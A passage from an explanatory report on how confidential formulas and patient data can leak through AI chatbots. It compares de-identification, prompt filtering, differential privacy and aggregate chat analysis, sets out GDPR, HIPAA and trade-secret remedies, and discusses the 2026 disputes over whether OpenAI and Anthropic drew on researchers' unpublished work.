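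These exposures can affect both kinds of information, but a name makes personal data much easier to find. Someone searching for the patient's name could find a shared copy of the pharmacist's note, while a rival would have to search for something in the formula or find it by luck. If the chain found the page quickly and had it removed, it could argue, as in *Bunner*, that the posting was too obscure or short-lived to end secrecy. But the chain might never learn of a link its pharmacist created from a personal account.

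### Whether a competitor has obtained a secret this way

Neither these studies nor the lawsuits involving Trinidad, Sundstrom and Capconvert document a competitor obtaining a trade secret from a public AI model. The experiments used invented secrets or text from the public internet. IBM's study counts breaches of intellectual property, but its published figures do not show whether any competitor got the information from a chatbot.

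In January 2023 the news site Insider reported that a lawyer at Amazon had warned staff not to give ChatGPT confidential information, because its answers had closely matched internal Amazon material. Nobody showed that Amazon's text had been in the training data. ChatGPT had been public for only about two months, and similar answers could have come from public sources.

A rival that obtained a trade secret from an AI system's answer would have little reason to say so, and might not even realise that the answer came from another company's confidential text. The owner would see only a competing product and would probably need the AI provider's records to trace how it came about. The absence of a known case is therefore weak evidence that none has happened. A leak of personal data is easier to notice, because the person can recognise the facts about themselves.

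Most known disputes, such as those over Sundstrom and Dorsia's engineer, involve people who already had access to the information. On current evidence, employers have more reason to worry about departing staff, and about AI agents that write to outsiders, than about a chatbot repeating their secrets to a stranger.

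## Why methods that protect personal data can miss trade secrets

Companies can guard against leaks by stripping identifying details from text, screening prompts before staff send them, limiting how much a model learns from any one record, or studying chats only in bulk. Computer scientists developed most of these methods to protect people, and they work by breaking the link between a piece of information and a person. They can therefore miss a trade secret such as a dosing formula, which isn't tied to a person.

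### De-identifying the pharmacist's note

HIPAA's Privacy Rule allows two ways to de-identify health data. Under the "safe harbor" method, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, street addresses, phone numbers, medical record numbers, full-face photographs and every date tied to the patient except the year. The last kind covers any other unique number, characteristic or code. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify the patient. Under the "expert determination" method, a person with suitable statistical training finds that the risk of identification is very small and documents the analysis.

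The GDPR has no list of identifiers whose removal makes data anonymous. Data are anonymous if no method of identifying the person is reasonably likely to be used, given its cost, the time it takes and the available technology. Replacing the patient's name with a code usually does not make the note anonymous for the hospital, which can look the code up. In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *EDPS v SRB* that coded data are not necessarily personal data for every recipient, so the same note could be personal data for the hospital but not for the chatbot's provider.

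Kidney results are not on the list of identifiers, so an American pharmacist who deleted the patient's name and the test date would probably satisfy the safe harbor, unless the results were unusual enough to make the patient recognisable. Her note would still contain the entire formula, along with a few test values.

Suppose the formula gives 4.2 milligrams of the drug for each unit of kidney clearance, a measure of how fast the kidneys filter blood, plus 60 milligrams. The pharmacist cannot delete the formula, because she is asking the chatbot to check it. Blurring the numbers doesn't work either. A researcher can often replace a patient's age of 47 with "40 to 49" and still do useful work, but if the pharmacist rounds 4.2 to 4, the chatbot will calculate the wrong dose, 180 milligrams instead of 186 for a patient with a clearance of 30. A rival that obtained the note would still have a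 close approximation of the formula.

Even deleting the formula may not protect it. If one anonymous record shows a clearance of 20 and a dose of 144 milligrams, and another shows a clearance of 30 and a dose of 186, anyone who suspects a straight-line rule can work out that the dose is 4.2 times the clearance plus 60. A real formula would probably have more terms and need more records, but a hospital chain has thousands. A vendor whose contract allows it to keep de-identified treatment records could therefore work out the formula without receiving it.

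De-identification can also fail to protect people. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), researchers masked the identifying details in ChatGPT conversations from a group of at most 12 people, then gave 30 of the conversations to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named one user by combining an affiliation, a professional role, a rough location, the topics discussed and the timing of activities. For most of the other conversations, it could only narrow the search to a broad group. One success in a small experiment is little evidence of how often this happens, but it illustrates why the GDPR's test for personal data covers more than names.

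When a pharmacist asks an AI service about a patient and a secret formula, more careful editing can hide the patient's identity by removing more clues, but hiding the formula the same way removes the information the pharmacist wants to discuss.

### What detection software recognises

Editing by hand is slow, so many companies use software to check prompts. Some personal details are easy to find because they follow a pattern. A payment card number has a set length and ends in a digit calculated from the others. Names have no fixed pattern, but a model trained on labelled examples can usually recognise them from the surrounding words.

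A trade secret has no typical appearance, and whether a text contains one depends partly on what competitors know. If a journal published a secret dosing formula on a Tuesday, a prompt with that formula in it would contain a trade secret on Monday but not on Wednesday, even if the wording was identical.

Tests of detection software mostly concern personal details. *PII-Bench* (Shen, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find such details in 2,842 invented prompts and then judge which of them the user's question required. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that were correct with the share of real items found, and is 1 for a perfect result. The best model scored 0.90 at finding personal details in descriptions of one person, compared with 0.97 for human volunteers. At judging which details a question required, GPT-4o scored 0.63, or 0.72 with the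 best prompting method, while people scored 0.95. The models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

Judging which details are relevant matters because hiding everything makes answers worse. When Shen and colleagues masked every personal detail, the usefulness of GPT-4o's answers fell to 0.52 on a scale where answers to the unmasked text scored 1. When they masked only the details the question did not need, usefulness was 0.89, and 83% of the details stayed hidden.

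Answering the pharmacist's question requires the kidney results and the formula but not the patient's name, so a system that did this task perfectly would delete the name and send the formula. The benchmark's seven categories are names, identifying codes, places, organisations, demographic facts, dates, and quantities such as income. None of these would prompt a system to look for a business secret.

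Desai, Tang and colleagues (2026) came closer to a test on business information in *SafeGPT*. Their software first looks for fixed patterns such as passwords and card numbers, then for names of projects and customers, and finally compares the prompt with a map of the company's internal documents. Depending on the risk, it blocks the prompt, warns the user or replaces the sensitive words. They compared it with simpler methods on invented prompts, some containing personal details and others set in healthcare, finance and companies with proprietary information.

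| Method | Risky prompts caught, personal details | Risky prompts caught, workplace scenarios | Harmless prompts flagged, workplace scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGPT | 70% | 68% | 79% |
| Fixed patterns | 67% | 68% | 50% |
| Name recognition | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| Keyword list | 40% | 100% | 50% |

No method flagged a harmless prompt in the set with personal details. In the workplace scenarios, SafeGPT flagged about four out of five harmless prompts, largely because its document map reacted to proprietary terms mentioned innocently. Desai and colleagues say they deliberately preferred blocking too much. Their introduction reports a false alarm rate below 12%, which does not match these results.

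Judging by the percentages, the workplace set held only about 50 prompts, 22 of them risky. It also mixed patient data with business information, so it does not show how well any method finds trade secrets alone. The keyword list probably scored perfectly because of how the researchers wrote the prompts, since an employee who retypes a formula has no reason to include a word from the list.

The keyword result suggests a workable approach, because a company knows what its secrets are even if software cannot recognize them. It can label the files and block their upload, or check prompts for the formula's particular coefficients. Labels also help show that the company took reasonable measures. But a file listing every secret for the software to look for is itself worth stealing. A system that blocks most harmless questions would also drive staff to their personal accounts, where no company filter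 applies.

### Differential privacy

Filters can miss things before a provider trains a model, so researchers have looked for ways to limit what training itself can reveal. The strictest is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the result of a computation. In its simplest form, the condition is:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

D and D′ are two sets of training data that differ by one record. M is the training process, which includes some randomness, and S is any set of possible results. P is probability, and e is about 2.718. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. *Differentially Private Language Models Benefit from Public Pre-training* (Kerrigan, Slack and Tuyls, 2020) uses a common version that adds a small probability δ (delta) to the right-hand side to allow for rare failures.

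When ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65. If a model trained without a certain memo has a one-in-a-million chance of completing some prompt with the dosing formula, adding the memo to the training data can raise that chance to at most 1.65 in a million.

Training adjusts a model's parameters in response to batches of examples. In the private version, developers limit how much any one example can change the parameters, then add random noise to hide the effect of a single example, such as a memo.

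#### Forty copies of one formula

A formula that a hospital chain uses every day will appear in many documents, such as guidelines, training slides and emails. Suppose it appears in 40 documents, each counted as a record. Removing one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.65, so removing all 40 can change it by a factor of up to 1.65^40. In general, if the limit for one record is a factor of e^ε, the limit for k records is e^(kε).

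Here kε is 40 × 0.5 = 20, and e^20 is about 485 million. The condition would still hold if the one-in-a-million chance became a certainty, so it guarantees the formula no protection. To limit the combined influence of all 40 documents to a factor of 1.65, the provider would need an ε of 0.0125 for each document, which requires far more noise.

Differential privacy is meant to let a model learn what many records have in common while hiding what is particular to one. In the chain's treatment records, it is meant to hide a patient's kidney result but not the dosing rule that the records share. A model trained on thousands of kidney results and doses could learn the rule even if no document stated it.

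Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, make a broader version of this argument about private conversations. They point out that differential privacy gives a meaningful guarantee only if the information has clear borders, which information in text rarely does. In one of their examples, Alice tells Bob about her divorce and Bob discusses it with Charlie. Deleting all of Alice's messages would still leave the divorce in Bob's messages. Another example is a company credit card shared by more than a hundred employees. The argument applies even more strongly to a trade secret in daily use, because the company has to tell its staff the secret so they can use it.

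#### What the bound does not show

The guarantee covers the worst case, so a model may not reveal the formula even when the bound is enormous. The guarantee also concerns only training, so it does not apply to a formula in the model's context.

Personal data can have the same problem. A dialysis patient with three visits a week has about 156 records a year, and at ε = 0.5 each, the limit for all of them together would be e^78. The hospital can deal with this by treating everything about one patient as a single record, as Kerrigan and colleagues suggest for people who contribute several sentences. That is fairly easy when each record carries a patient number. It is harder for a formula, which has no such number and which staff may write as an equation in one document and a dosing table in another.

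Repetition weakens the privacy guarantee of Google's VaultGemma, a billion-parameter model trained with differential privacy from the start. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. According to the report, training could sample the same document up to seven times, and repeated sequences count as separate units. For a short document that appeared once, the bound is e^2, or about 7.4. If it appeared seven times in separate sequences, the bound is e^14, or about 1.2 million. The same rule applies to a fact that different documents state in different words, though the report does not discuss that case.

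Google's researchers also tested the model for memorisation. They took about a million samples of the training text, gave the model 50 tokens from each and compared its continuation with the next 50. They detected no memorised text, exact or approximate, while every other Gemma model they tested had memorised some. This is good evidence that differential privacy prevents copying, even of passages repeated a few times during training. But the test would not detect a model that had learned a formula and could state it in new words.

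#### Protecting a whole company at once

A provider could instead treat everything that one business customer sends as a single record. With ε = 0.5, the limit of 1.65 would then apply to all 40 documents together. The limit would not cover copies elsewhere, such as in the pharmacist's personal account.

Applying differential privacy to each business customer's data as a whole would make the model less accurate. Training has to average over many records to make the added noise tolerable, and VaultGemma used about 518,000 sequences at each step. A provider has far fewer business customers than sequences, and it would have to give a hospital chain with a million prompts no more influence on the model than a florist with ten.

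VaultGemma is less capable than comparable ordinary models, even though it offers only the easier guarantee. According to its report, it is about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 11%, while a Gemma 3 model of the same size scored 40%. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found a smaller gap in longer answers. On scientific topics, VaultGemma's average score for factual accuracy was 39.5%, compared with 50.4% for the Gemma 3 model. Differences in design and training data may account for some of both gaps.

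Methods that need less computation have similar limits. *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (Saha and Sinha, 2025) reviews deduplication, which removes repeated passages from training data, and unlearning, which adjusts a trained model so that it becomes less likely to produce a chosen text. Deduplication would reduce 40 pasted copies of a formula to one, but the methods the paper describes look for exact matches and would miss a paraphrase. Unlearning requires someone to specify the text, so the hospital chain would have to give the provider its formula again, in every wording it wanted unlearned.

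Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people meant for the public. This would protect the patient and the formula equally, because neither the patient nor the chain meant to make their information public. It would also stop providers from training models on customers' chats.

### What topic statistics reveal

Providers also analyse chats without training on them, to find out what people use their services for. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built so that its analysts could do this without reading conversations. An AI model summarises each chat in at most two sentences, leaving out names and other personal details. The system groups similar summaries, discards any group with too few accounts or conversations, and has a model write a title for each of the rest. Another check then removes groups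 whose descriptions contain private information.

In a sample of 5,000 conversations, about 10% contained private information before processing. The share fell to about 1.5% in the summaries, and the team found none in the group descriptions that analysts see. The team counts details that identify a small organisation as private information, so a description naming a 15-person company would fail the privacy check. However, the privacy scale measures whether a text identifies someone, not what a competitor could learn from it.

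Suppose 60 people at four companies are developing ways to dose a particular drug by kidney function, and 30 of them use the same chatbot. If the system requires a topic to come from at least 20 accounts, this one passes. A title such as "adjust doses of this drug for kidney patients" identifies nobody and would get a good privacy score. But a fifth company that saw it would learn that others were working on the problem. If it also saw that the group had doubled in size since the spring, it would learn that the work was speeding up. The minimum number of accounts protects individuals by hiding them among other users, but in a small field those users may all work for the companies that want to keep the work quiet.

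Tamkin and colleagues recognise a version of this risk. They note that combined data might reveal sensitive information about a community without revealing anything about an individual, though they think this is unlikely. They also found it hard to apply formal guarantees such as differential privacy to written descriptions.

*Urania* (2025) describes a system that produces topic summaries with a differential privacy guarantee. Such a guarantee hides whether any one person contributed, but it would not hide the topic. A standard method for publishing a single count with ε = 0.5 adds random noise that shifts the count by about two on average, so the 30 people might appear as 28 or 33. The published figure would still show that about 30 people were interested in the topic, without revealing whether a particular scientist was among them.

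The formula is fairly safe from this kind of analysis, because a two-sentence summary of a topic is unlikely to include the coefficients. But a competitor could learn the direction of the research, which may be worth a lot to a company that has not yet applied for a patent.

Published statistics have so far been much broader than in this example. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists and compared seven fields, such as biology and physics. OpenAI's page on the study, also titled *Science at the Frontier*, reports that 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. A figure for all of biology does not reveal anyone's project, but the messages behind it would allow a much narrower analysis. According to 许 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* in the newspaper China Science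 Daily, the researchers sorted the messages with software and did not read each one. This protects the scientists' privacy but does not limit how narrow the categories could be.

Outside researchers are also beginning to choose the questions. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three research groups designed their own studies. Anthropic collected the data and gave the groups only combined results.

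A provider's own staff may be able to see more than outsiders can. When Anthropic used Clio to look for abuse, it did not apply the minimum group sizes and could trace results to individual accounts, though only a small number of authorised employees had access. This access matters more as AI companies start doing scientific research and competing with some of their customers.

Two disputes in 2026 raised this concern. Ferreira's *OpenAI solution for the Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* (2026) reported that a researcher working on a related proof believed his sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had influenced the company's direction. According to Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026), which summarises a report in Science, OpenAI investigated and said that recent Codex activity by the mathematicians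 Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge could not have influenced its model or the result. In the other dispute, the biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre shared unpublished drafts with Claude before Anthropic announced a newly identified enzyme system similar to those his group studied. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts.

Neither scientist claimed to have proof, and people working on the same problem often reach similar results independently. The disputes show how hard it is for a customer to check. Anthropic's reply was about training, but topic analysis is a separate use of the same chats.

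### Safeguards that suit a secret

Removing names leaves a trade secret's value intact, so a safeguard has to limit who receives the content. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) also recommends controlling access to personal data in chat logs, and collecting less of it, instead of relying on superficial redaction. These logs are hard to anonymise because a person's wording can reveal who they are.

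A hospital chain could keep the formula in a file that only its dosing pharmacists can open, and let an AI assistant read the file only when one of those pharmacists is using the assistant. This is safer than training a model on the formula, because the chain can choose who opens a file, whereas everyone who uses a model uses the same parameters.

The chain could also keep the formula away from the model altogether by running a small program on its own servers that takes a kidney result and returns a dose for the assistant to pass on. Pharmacists would have no formula to paste, so the provider would never receive it. But the provider could still accumulate pairs of kidney results and doses, and as few as two pairs might reveal a simple formula. The chain would need to limit or delete those pairs as well.

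If the chain runs an open model, one that anyone can download, on its own computers, it sends nothing to a provider. The *Monsanto* problem does not arise, because no outsider receives the formula and employees already owe the chain a duty of confidence. Research POP notes that local models require technical resources and may offer fewer features than hosted services. The chain also becomes responsible for security. If it stores every prompt in a log that all its IT staff can read, the formula is still exposed, now on the chain's own servers.

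For a company that needs a stronger hosted model, zero data retention is the nearest substitute. Once the provider has deleted a prompt, its staff cannot review it or use it for later training or topic analysis. Anthropic excluded accounts with zero-retention agreements when it ran Clio. The chain still needs a confidentiality clause.

These measures also protect the kidney results, since they don't depend on the kind of information in the note. They don't replace de-identification, because the patient has an interest in limiting how many of the chain's own pharmacists see his name.

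## What each law offers after a leak or misuse

A hospital chain can take all these precautions and still learn that a pharmacist has pasted a patient's kidney results and a secret dosing formula into her personal chatbot account. Only the disclosure of the kidney results starts a legal deadline, although losing the formula might cost the chain far more.

| | GDPR | HIPAA | Trade secret law |
|---|---|---|---|
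| Notice of a leak | To the regulator within 72 hours, and to the people affected if the risk to them is high | To the people affected within 60 days, and to HHS | No general duty |
| Who can act | Regulators and the person concerned | HHS and state attorneys general | The holder, and prosecutors in cases of theft |
| Money | Fines, plus compensation for the person | Penalties paid to the government | Damages or a royalty for the holder |
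| Seeing the records | A copy of one's data, normally within a month | A copy of one's health records, normally within 30 days | Only through a lawsuit |
| Deletion | A right, with exceptions | No right | By court order |

### Notice of a leak

Under the GDPR, a breach includes any unauthorised disclosure of personal data, so a chain's own employee can cause one. A European chain would have 72 hours after discovering the breach to notify its data protection authority, unless the disclosure was unlikely to put the patient at risk. It would also have to tell the patient if the risk to him was high. One man's kidney results in a log that few people can open might not pose a high risk, but the HIV results of 4,000 patients on a public web page would. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would extend the deadline to 96 hours and require chains to notify the authority only of high-risk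 breaches.

HIPAA presumes that a forbidden disclosure is a breach unless the hospital can show a low probability that the information was compromised. The hospital considers how sensitive the information was, who received it, whether that person looked at it, and how far the hospital has reduced the risk. An American hospital chain would therefore want the provider to confirm that nobody had opened the chat. The hospital must notify the patient without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days at most. If a breach affects fewer than 500 people, the hospital can wait until after the end of the calendar year to report it to HHS.

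Neither the DTSA nor the EU directive requires a company that exposes someone else's trade secret to tell the owner. US state data breach laws mostly cover personal details such as Social Security numbers. Companies listed on US stock exchanges must report a cybersecurity incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it is material, but the report need not list whose secrets the intruder copied. A company might therefore first learn of a break-in at its contract laboratory from one of these reports.

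A contract can fill this gap, so the notice clause matters a great deal for the formula. Under the DTSA, the owner of a secret normally has three years to sue from when it discovered the misappropriation or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence. An owner that discovers the misappropriation late may therefore still have time to sue, but by then a competitor may have published the secret.

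### Penalties and lawsuits

A European regulator can fine an organisation up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for poor security or for failing to report a breach. The limits double if the organisation had no legal basis for using the data or ignored a person's rights. Fines go to the state, but the patient can sue for compensation. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a person's fear of future misuse can count as damage if the person proves it. The agency had to prove that its security had been appropriate.

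HIPAA gives patients no right to sue. In *Acara v. Banks* (2006), a federal appeals court rejected a woman's lawsuit accusing a doctor of disclosing her medical information without consent while giving evidence. She could complain to HHS, which decides whether to investigate. Some state courts let patients sue under state law and use HIPAA to show how a careful clinic would have behaved. Connecticut's highest court allowed this in the case of Emily Byrne, whose clinic had sent her records to a court without telling her.

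A trade secret holder has to bring and pay for its own case. No regulator fines a company for being careless with its own secrets, and none routinely fines companies for taking someone else's. Under the DTSA, a court can order the defendant to stop and can award the holder's losses, plus any of the defendant's gains not already counted in those losses. If a rival's use of the formula cost the hospital chain $300,000 in licence fees and separately saved the rival $500,000 in research, the chain could recover $800,000. The court could add up to twice that amount if the misappropriation was wilful and malicious. When losses are hard to measure, the court can instead set a reasonable royalty, the price a willing buyer might have paid for a licence.

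Theft of a trade secret is also a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors must show that the thief meant to benefit someone other than the owner and intended or knew that the theft would harm the owner. An engineer who sells a battery design to a competitor meets these conditions, but a pharmacist who checks a dose does not.

### What the Federal Trade Commission can enforce

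The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, which gives it a way to protect both halves of the pharmacist's note. In January 2024 its technology staff published *AI Companies: Uphold Your Privacy and Confidentiality Commitments*, which warned that an AI provider could break the law by breaking its promises to customers, including businesses, for example by secretly training on data it had promised not to use. The staff also noted that a provider may be able to infer a business customer's size and growth rate from the customer's use of the service.

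This was a staff statement, not a binding rule, and a business cannot force the FTC to take up its complaint. The approach also depends on the provider having made a promise, so the FTC would have little to enforce if a pharmacist had used a service whose consumer terms permitted training.

The following month, the FTC acted on the same principle against Avast, a maker of antivirus software. It alleged that Avast had sold its users' browsing histories through a subsidiary after telling them that its software would protect their privacy. Under the settlement, Avast agreed to pay $16.5 million and to delete the data it had passed to the subsidiary and any products or algorithms the subsidiary had derived from that data. The case concerned consumers' personal data, so it did not test the FTC's position on business secrets.

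### Receiving a secret and using it

A trade secret holder that sues has to prove what the defendant did with the secret. xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in September 2025, failed at this step. Eight engineers and executives had left xAI for OpenAI within a few months. One of them, Xuechen Li, had allegedly uploaded xAI's entire source code to a personal cloud account, and another, Jimmy Fraiture, had allegedly copied source code to his own device.

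Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI on 24 February 2026. According to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary by the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden, she found that the complaint described what the employees had done before joining OpenAI but not what OpenAI had done. The departing employees had dealt with the same OpenAI recruiter over an encrypted messaging app and downloaded files while negotiating their jobs. But xAI did not allege that OpenAI had received any of the files, put them into its systems or made a job depend on them.

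An order that xAI had won earlier also weakened its case. The order kept Li from working at OpenAI until xAI could confirm that he had deleted its files, and OpenAI then withdrew his job offer. Because Li never started there, the court had no reason to infer that OpenAI had benefited from anything he took.

Lin let xAI amend its complaint, but on 15 June she dismissed the new version without allowing further amendments, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). The new version relied partly on OpenAI having asked Li about his past projects. Lin considered this a routine part of hiring and not an invitation to steal.

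A company that receives a secret misappropriates it only if it acquired the secret by improper means, disclosed it or used it. Beck Reed Riden explains that California is especially strict about this. Its courts reject the theory, accepted by some other American courts, that a person who moves to a very similar job will inevitably use a former employer's secrets. They reject it because it would stop people from changing jobs.

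The GDPR sets a much lower threshold, because storing personal data counts as processing and needs a legal basis. If the GDPR covered xAI's employees and one of the laptops that reached OpenAI had held a list of their home addresses, OpenAI would have needed a legal basis to keep the list, even if nobody opened it. The person suing or complaining would not have to show that OpenAI did anything with the addresses beyond storing them.

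xAI's case was about hiring, and no court has applied its reasoning to chat logs. By inference, a provider that stored the dosing formula because a pharmacist pasted it would probably not have misappropriated it, since the provider did nothing to encourage her and may not know that the formula is secret. The position could change once the chain writes to the provider and explains what happened. Under the DTSA, someone who uses or discloses a secret may be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that it reached them through a breach of duty. A prompt letter is therefore useful even if the provider never answers it.

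### Use inside a trained model

Most owners of stolen secrets prove use by comparing products. The software company Autodesk sued ZWCAD, alleging that ZWCAD's program contained the same bugs as its own, which ZWCAD could hardly have introduced independently. In another case, a company with no experience in an industry allegedly released a competing product soon after obtaining the plaintiff's secrets.

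*WeRide v. Huang* (2019) is the closest precedent for AI companies. WeRide, which develops self-driving cars, accused a former chief executive of copying its source code and founding a rival, AllRide. Ten weeks after another former employee left WeRide, AllRide demonstrated technology that WeRide's expert testified nobody could have built independently in that time. AllRide had also mounted its radar at the front of the roof, as WeRide did, while most competitors put it elsewhere. The judge found this evidence sufficient for a preliminary injunction, although WeRide had not yet been able to compare the two companies' code.

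A chatbot's answers contain fewer clues of this kind. A model's parameters do not record what it learned from each document, and providers constantly improve their models for reasons unrelated to any one customer. Beck Reed Riden quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, admitting in 2025 that developers did not understand how their own systems work.

A trade secret owner would do better to start by checking whether a particular chat was in the training set, which the provider's records may show. If it was, the provider has arguably used the secret by training on it. Showing that the chat improved the model is much harder, and a court would want evidence of that before awarding the provider's gains as damages. A royalty might be more realistic because it depends on what a licence would have cost.

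A company can also prepare for this problem before any leak by adding a meaningless digit in the tenth decimal place of a coefficient, too small to affect any dose, and recording the change. If a model later produced the formula with that digit, the company would have evidence like Autodesk's bugs. The formula without the digit would be weak evidence, because the model might have derived it from published studies.

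The provider holds all this evidence except the model's own answers. An American plaintiff can usually demand internal records only after its complaint survives a motion to dismiss, so it needs some facts about use before it can get the documents that would prove use. Beck Reed Riden recommends sending the defendant a demand to preserve its records before or when the suit begins. In *WeRide*, the judge eventually ruled against AllRide and its founders because they had destroyed evidence.

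### What deletion can achieve

The European patient can ask a provider that is a controller to erase his kidney results if, for instance, the provider had no legal basis for keeping them. The chain has no such right over its formula. It can have the pharmacist delete the chat, rely on a contract if it has one, or ask a court for an order. It should first save a copy of the chat as evidence of what leaked and when.

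A model that has already trained on the chat requires a stronger order. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, advised that regulators could order a developer to delete unlawfully used training data and, in serious cases, the model itself. The FTC can reach similar results through settlements like Avast's. The DTSA lets a court order active steps to protect a trade secret, which could include removing a model from service.

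The EU directive lets courts order the recall or destruction of "infringing goods", meaning goods that benefit significantly from a misused secret. It is unsettled whether a model counts as goods. A general chatbot trained on billions of documents would hardly benefit significantly from one secret formula among them. But if a software firm trained a small dosing model on the hospital chain's records, the chain could argue strongly that nearly all of the model's value came from its secret.

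The provider could also retrain the model without the disputed text, but this is expensive for a large model, and courts may think it disproportionate for a single note. A rival that has already learned a formula will still know it after any of these orders, so they are most useful soon after a leak, when the only copies are in the provider's systems.

### Buckmaster's question to OpenAI

In September 2026 two scientists asked AI companies whether their unpublished work had helped the companies make discoveries. The first was Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. He and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on problems related to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million reward, was to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down in finite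 time.

Buckmaster and Alpöge used Claude and Codex, and put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. Willison (2026) reported in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that they made a breakthrough on 15 August. On 1 September OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, and set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones. About 88 hours later its agents had proved that a flow can break down. Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that roughly 10,000 agents worked on the proof and that it cost millions of dollars. Buckmaster published the pair's results on 7 September, and OpenAI announced its own proof the next day.

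Buckmaster had already asked OpenAI whether the model had been trained on the pair's Codex sessions or had access to them. By his account, the company said the model had not searched users' data, but it did not reply when he asked about training again.

In its announcement, OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of the pair's work before the pair released it. OpenAI thought it unlikely that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, but said it could not rule this out. After an investigation, it issued a firmer denial. As Research POP reports it, that denial covers only the pair's recent Codex activity, though they had used Codex for most of a year.

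*OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Buckmaster has said he has no evidence that OpenAI used his team's data. The proofs themselves provide little evidence either. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the approaches appeared to be different, and OpenAI pointed out that the two teams had also proved different results about the related Euler equations.

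Fast results helped WeRide argue that its secrets had been copied, but they would not help Buckmaster much. Ten weeks was suspiciously fast for a start-up's engineers, whereas 88 hours may be normal for thousands of AI agents running at once. As AI speeds up research, fast results will become weaker evidence of copying.

Willison suggests another explanation for the timing. People who know that a solution exists may think it worth spending millions of dollars to find it, even if they know nothing about the method. OpenAI has said the rumour prompted its effort. The existence of an unpublished solution could itself be a valuable secret, but to sue over it, the pair would have to find out who passed it on and show that this person owed them a duty of confidence.

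Alpöge's job made the dispute more bitter. Buckmaster said OpenAI was willing to have him write a paper about its result but would not accept Alpöge as a co-author, because Alpöge worked for a competitor. OpenAI said it had offered to release the results together and recognise that the pair had been first.

### Rodríguez Mestre's question to Anthropic

On 23 September Anthropic announced that its agents had found an enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude did this with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, recognised the enzymes. His group had studied them since 2022 without publishing its findings, and knew about the repeats in the nearby DNA more than a year before the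 announcement.

The group had also used Claude regularly to write code and draft papers, and had shared unpublished information with it. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026) reports that the biologist wanted to know whether Claude had reached the result through its own reasoning or partly from his group's work. He worried that Anthropic had trained later models on what the group had typed into Claude.

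Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), which draws on a New York Times report, quotes the bioengineer Seth Shipman as saying that many researchers already knew of these systems. If so, Claude could have had the same starting points as the Copenhagen group without seeing its drafts.

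Rodríguez Mestre himself cannot say whether his group's research influenced the discovery, according to 张 (2026) in *AI开始“抢跑”，科研规则面临新考验*, a report for the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily.

### What each law would give a researcher

A trade secret claim by Buckmaster would face several obstacles. A proof can be scientific information under the DTSA, and its secrecy may have economic value, since the $1 million prize was meant for whoever solved the problem first. But he would have to show that he took reasonable measures to keep the proof secret, and he had entered his drafts into an outside company's tool. If he used a personal account, *Trinidad* would count against him. If he also had not opted out of training, he may even have given OpenAI permission for the use he suspects. He would also need some evidence that OpenAI used his drafts, and OpenAI could argue that its agents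 found the proof independently. Without more facts, a judge would probably dismiss the case at the same stage as xAI's, before OpenAI had to hand over any records.

Because Rodríguez Mestre is in Denmark, the GDPR lets him request a copy of his personal data from any controller without suing. If he used his own account, Anthropic is probably the controller. If the university bought the service, he would normally send the request to the university.

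The messages a scientist types into his own account are probably his personal data, though Anthropic might object that a DNA sequence is not information about him. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a candidate's answers in a professional exam are his personal data because they reflect his knowledge and way of thinking. That reasoning may not cover every file the scientist attached, such as a colleague's sequence data.

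The right of access would help him more by showing what the company did with his chats than by giving him a copy of them, which would tell him little new. Anthropic would have to state why it processed his data, including for training if that was one of the purposes. In a 2023 case brought by a customer of a Finnish bank, the court held that people may also learn when and why a company's staff consulted their data, though not usually which employees did so. A scientist could use this to check a company's assurance that its researchers had not opened his chats. The company's answer would not cover data it had made truly anonymous, and it could not show whether a model had learned anything from him.

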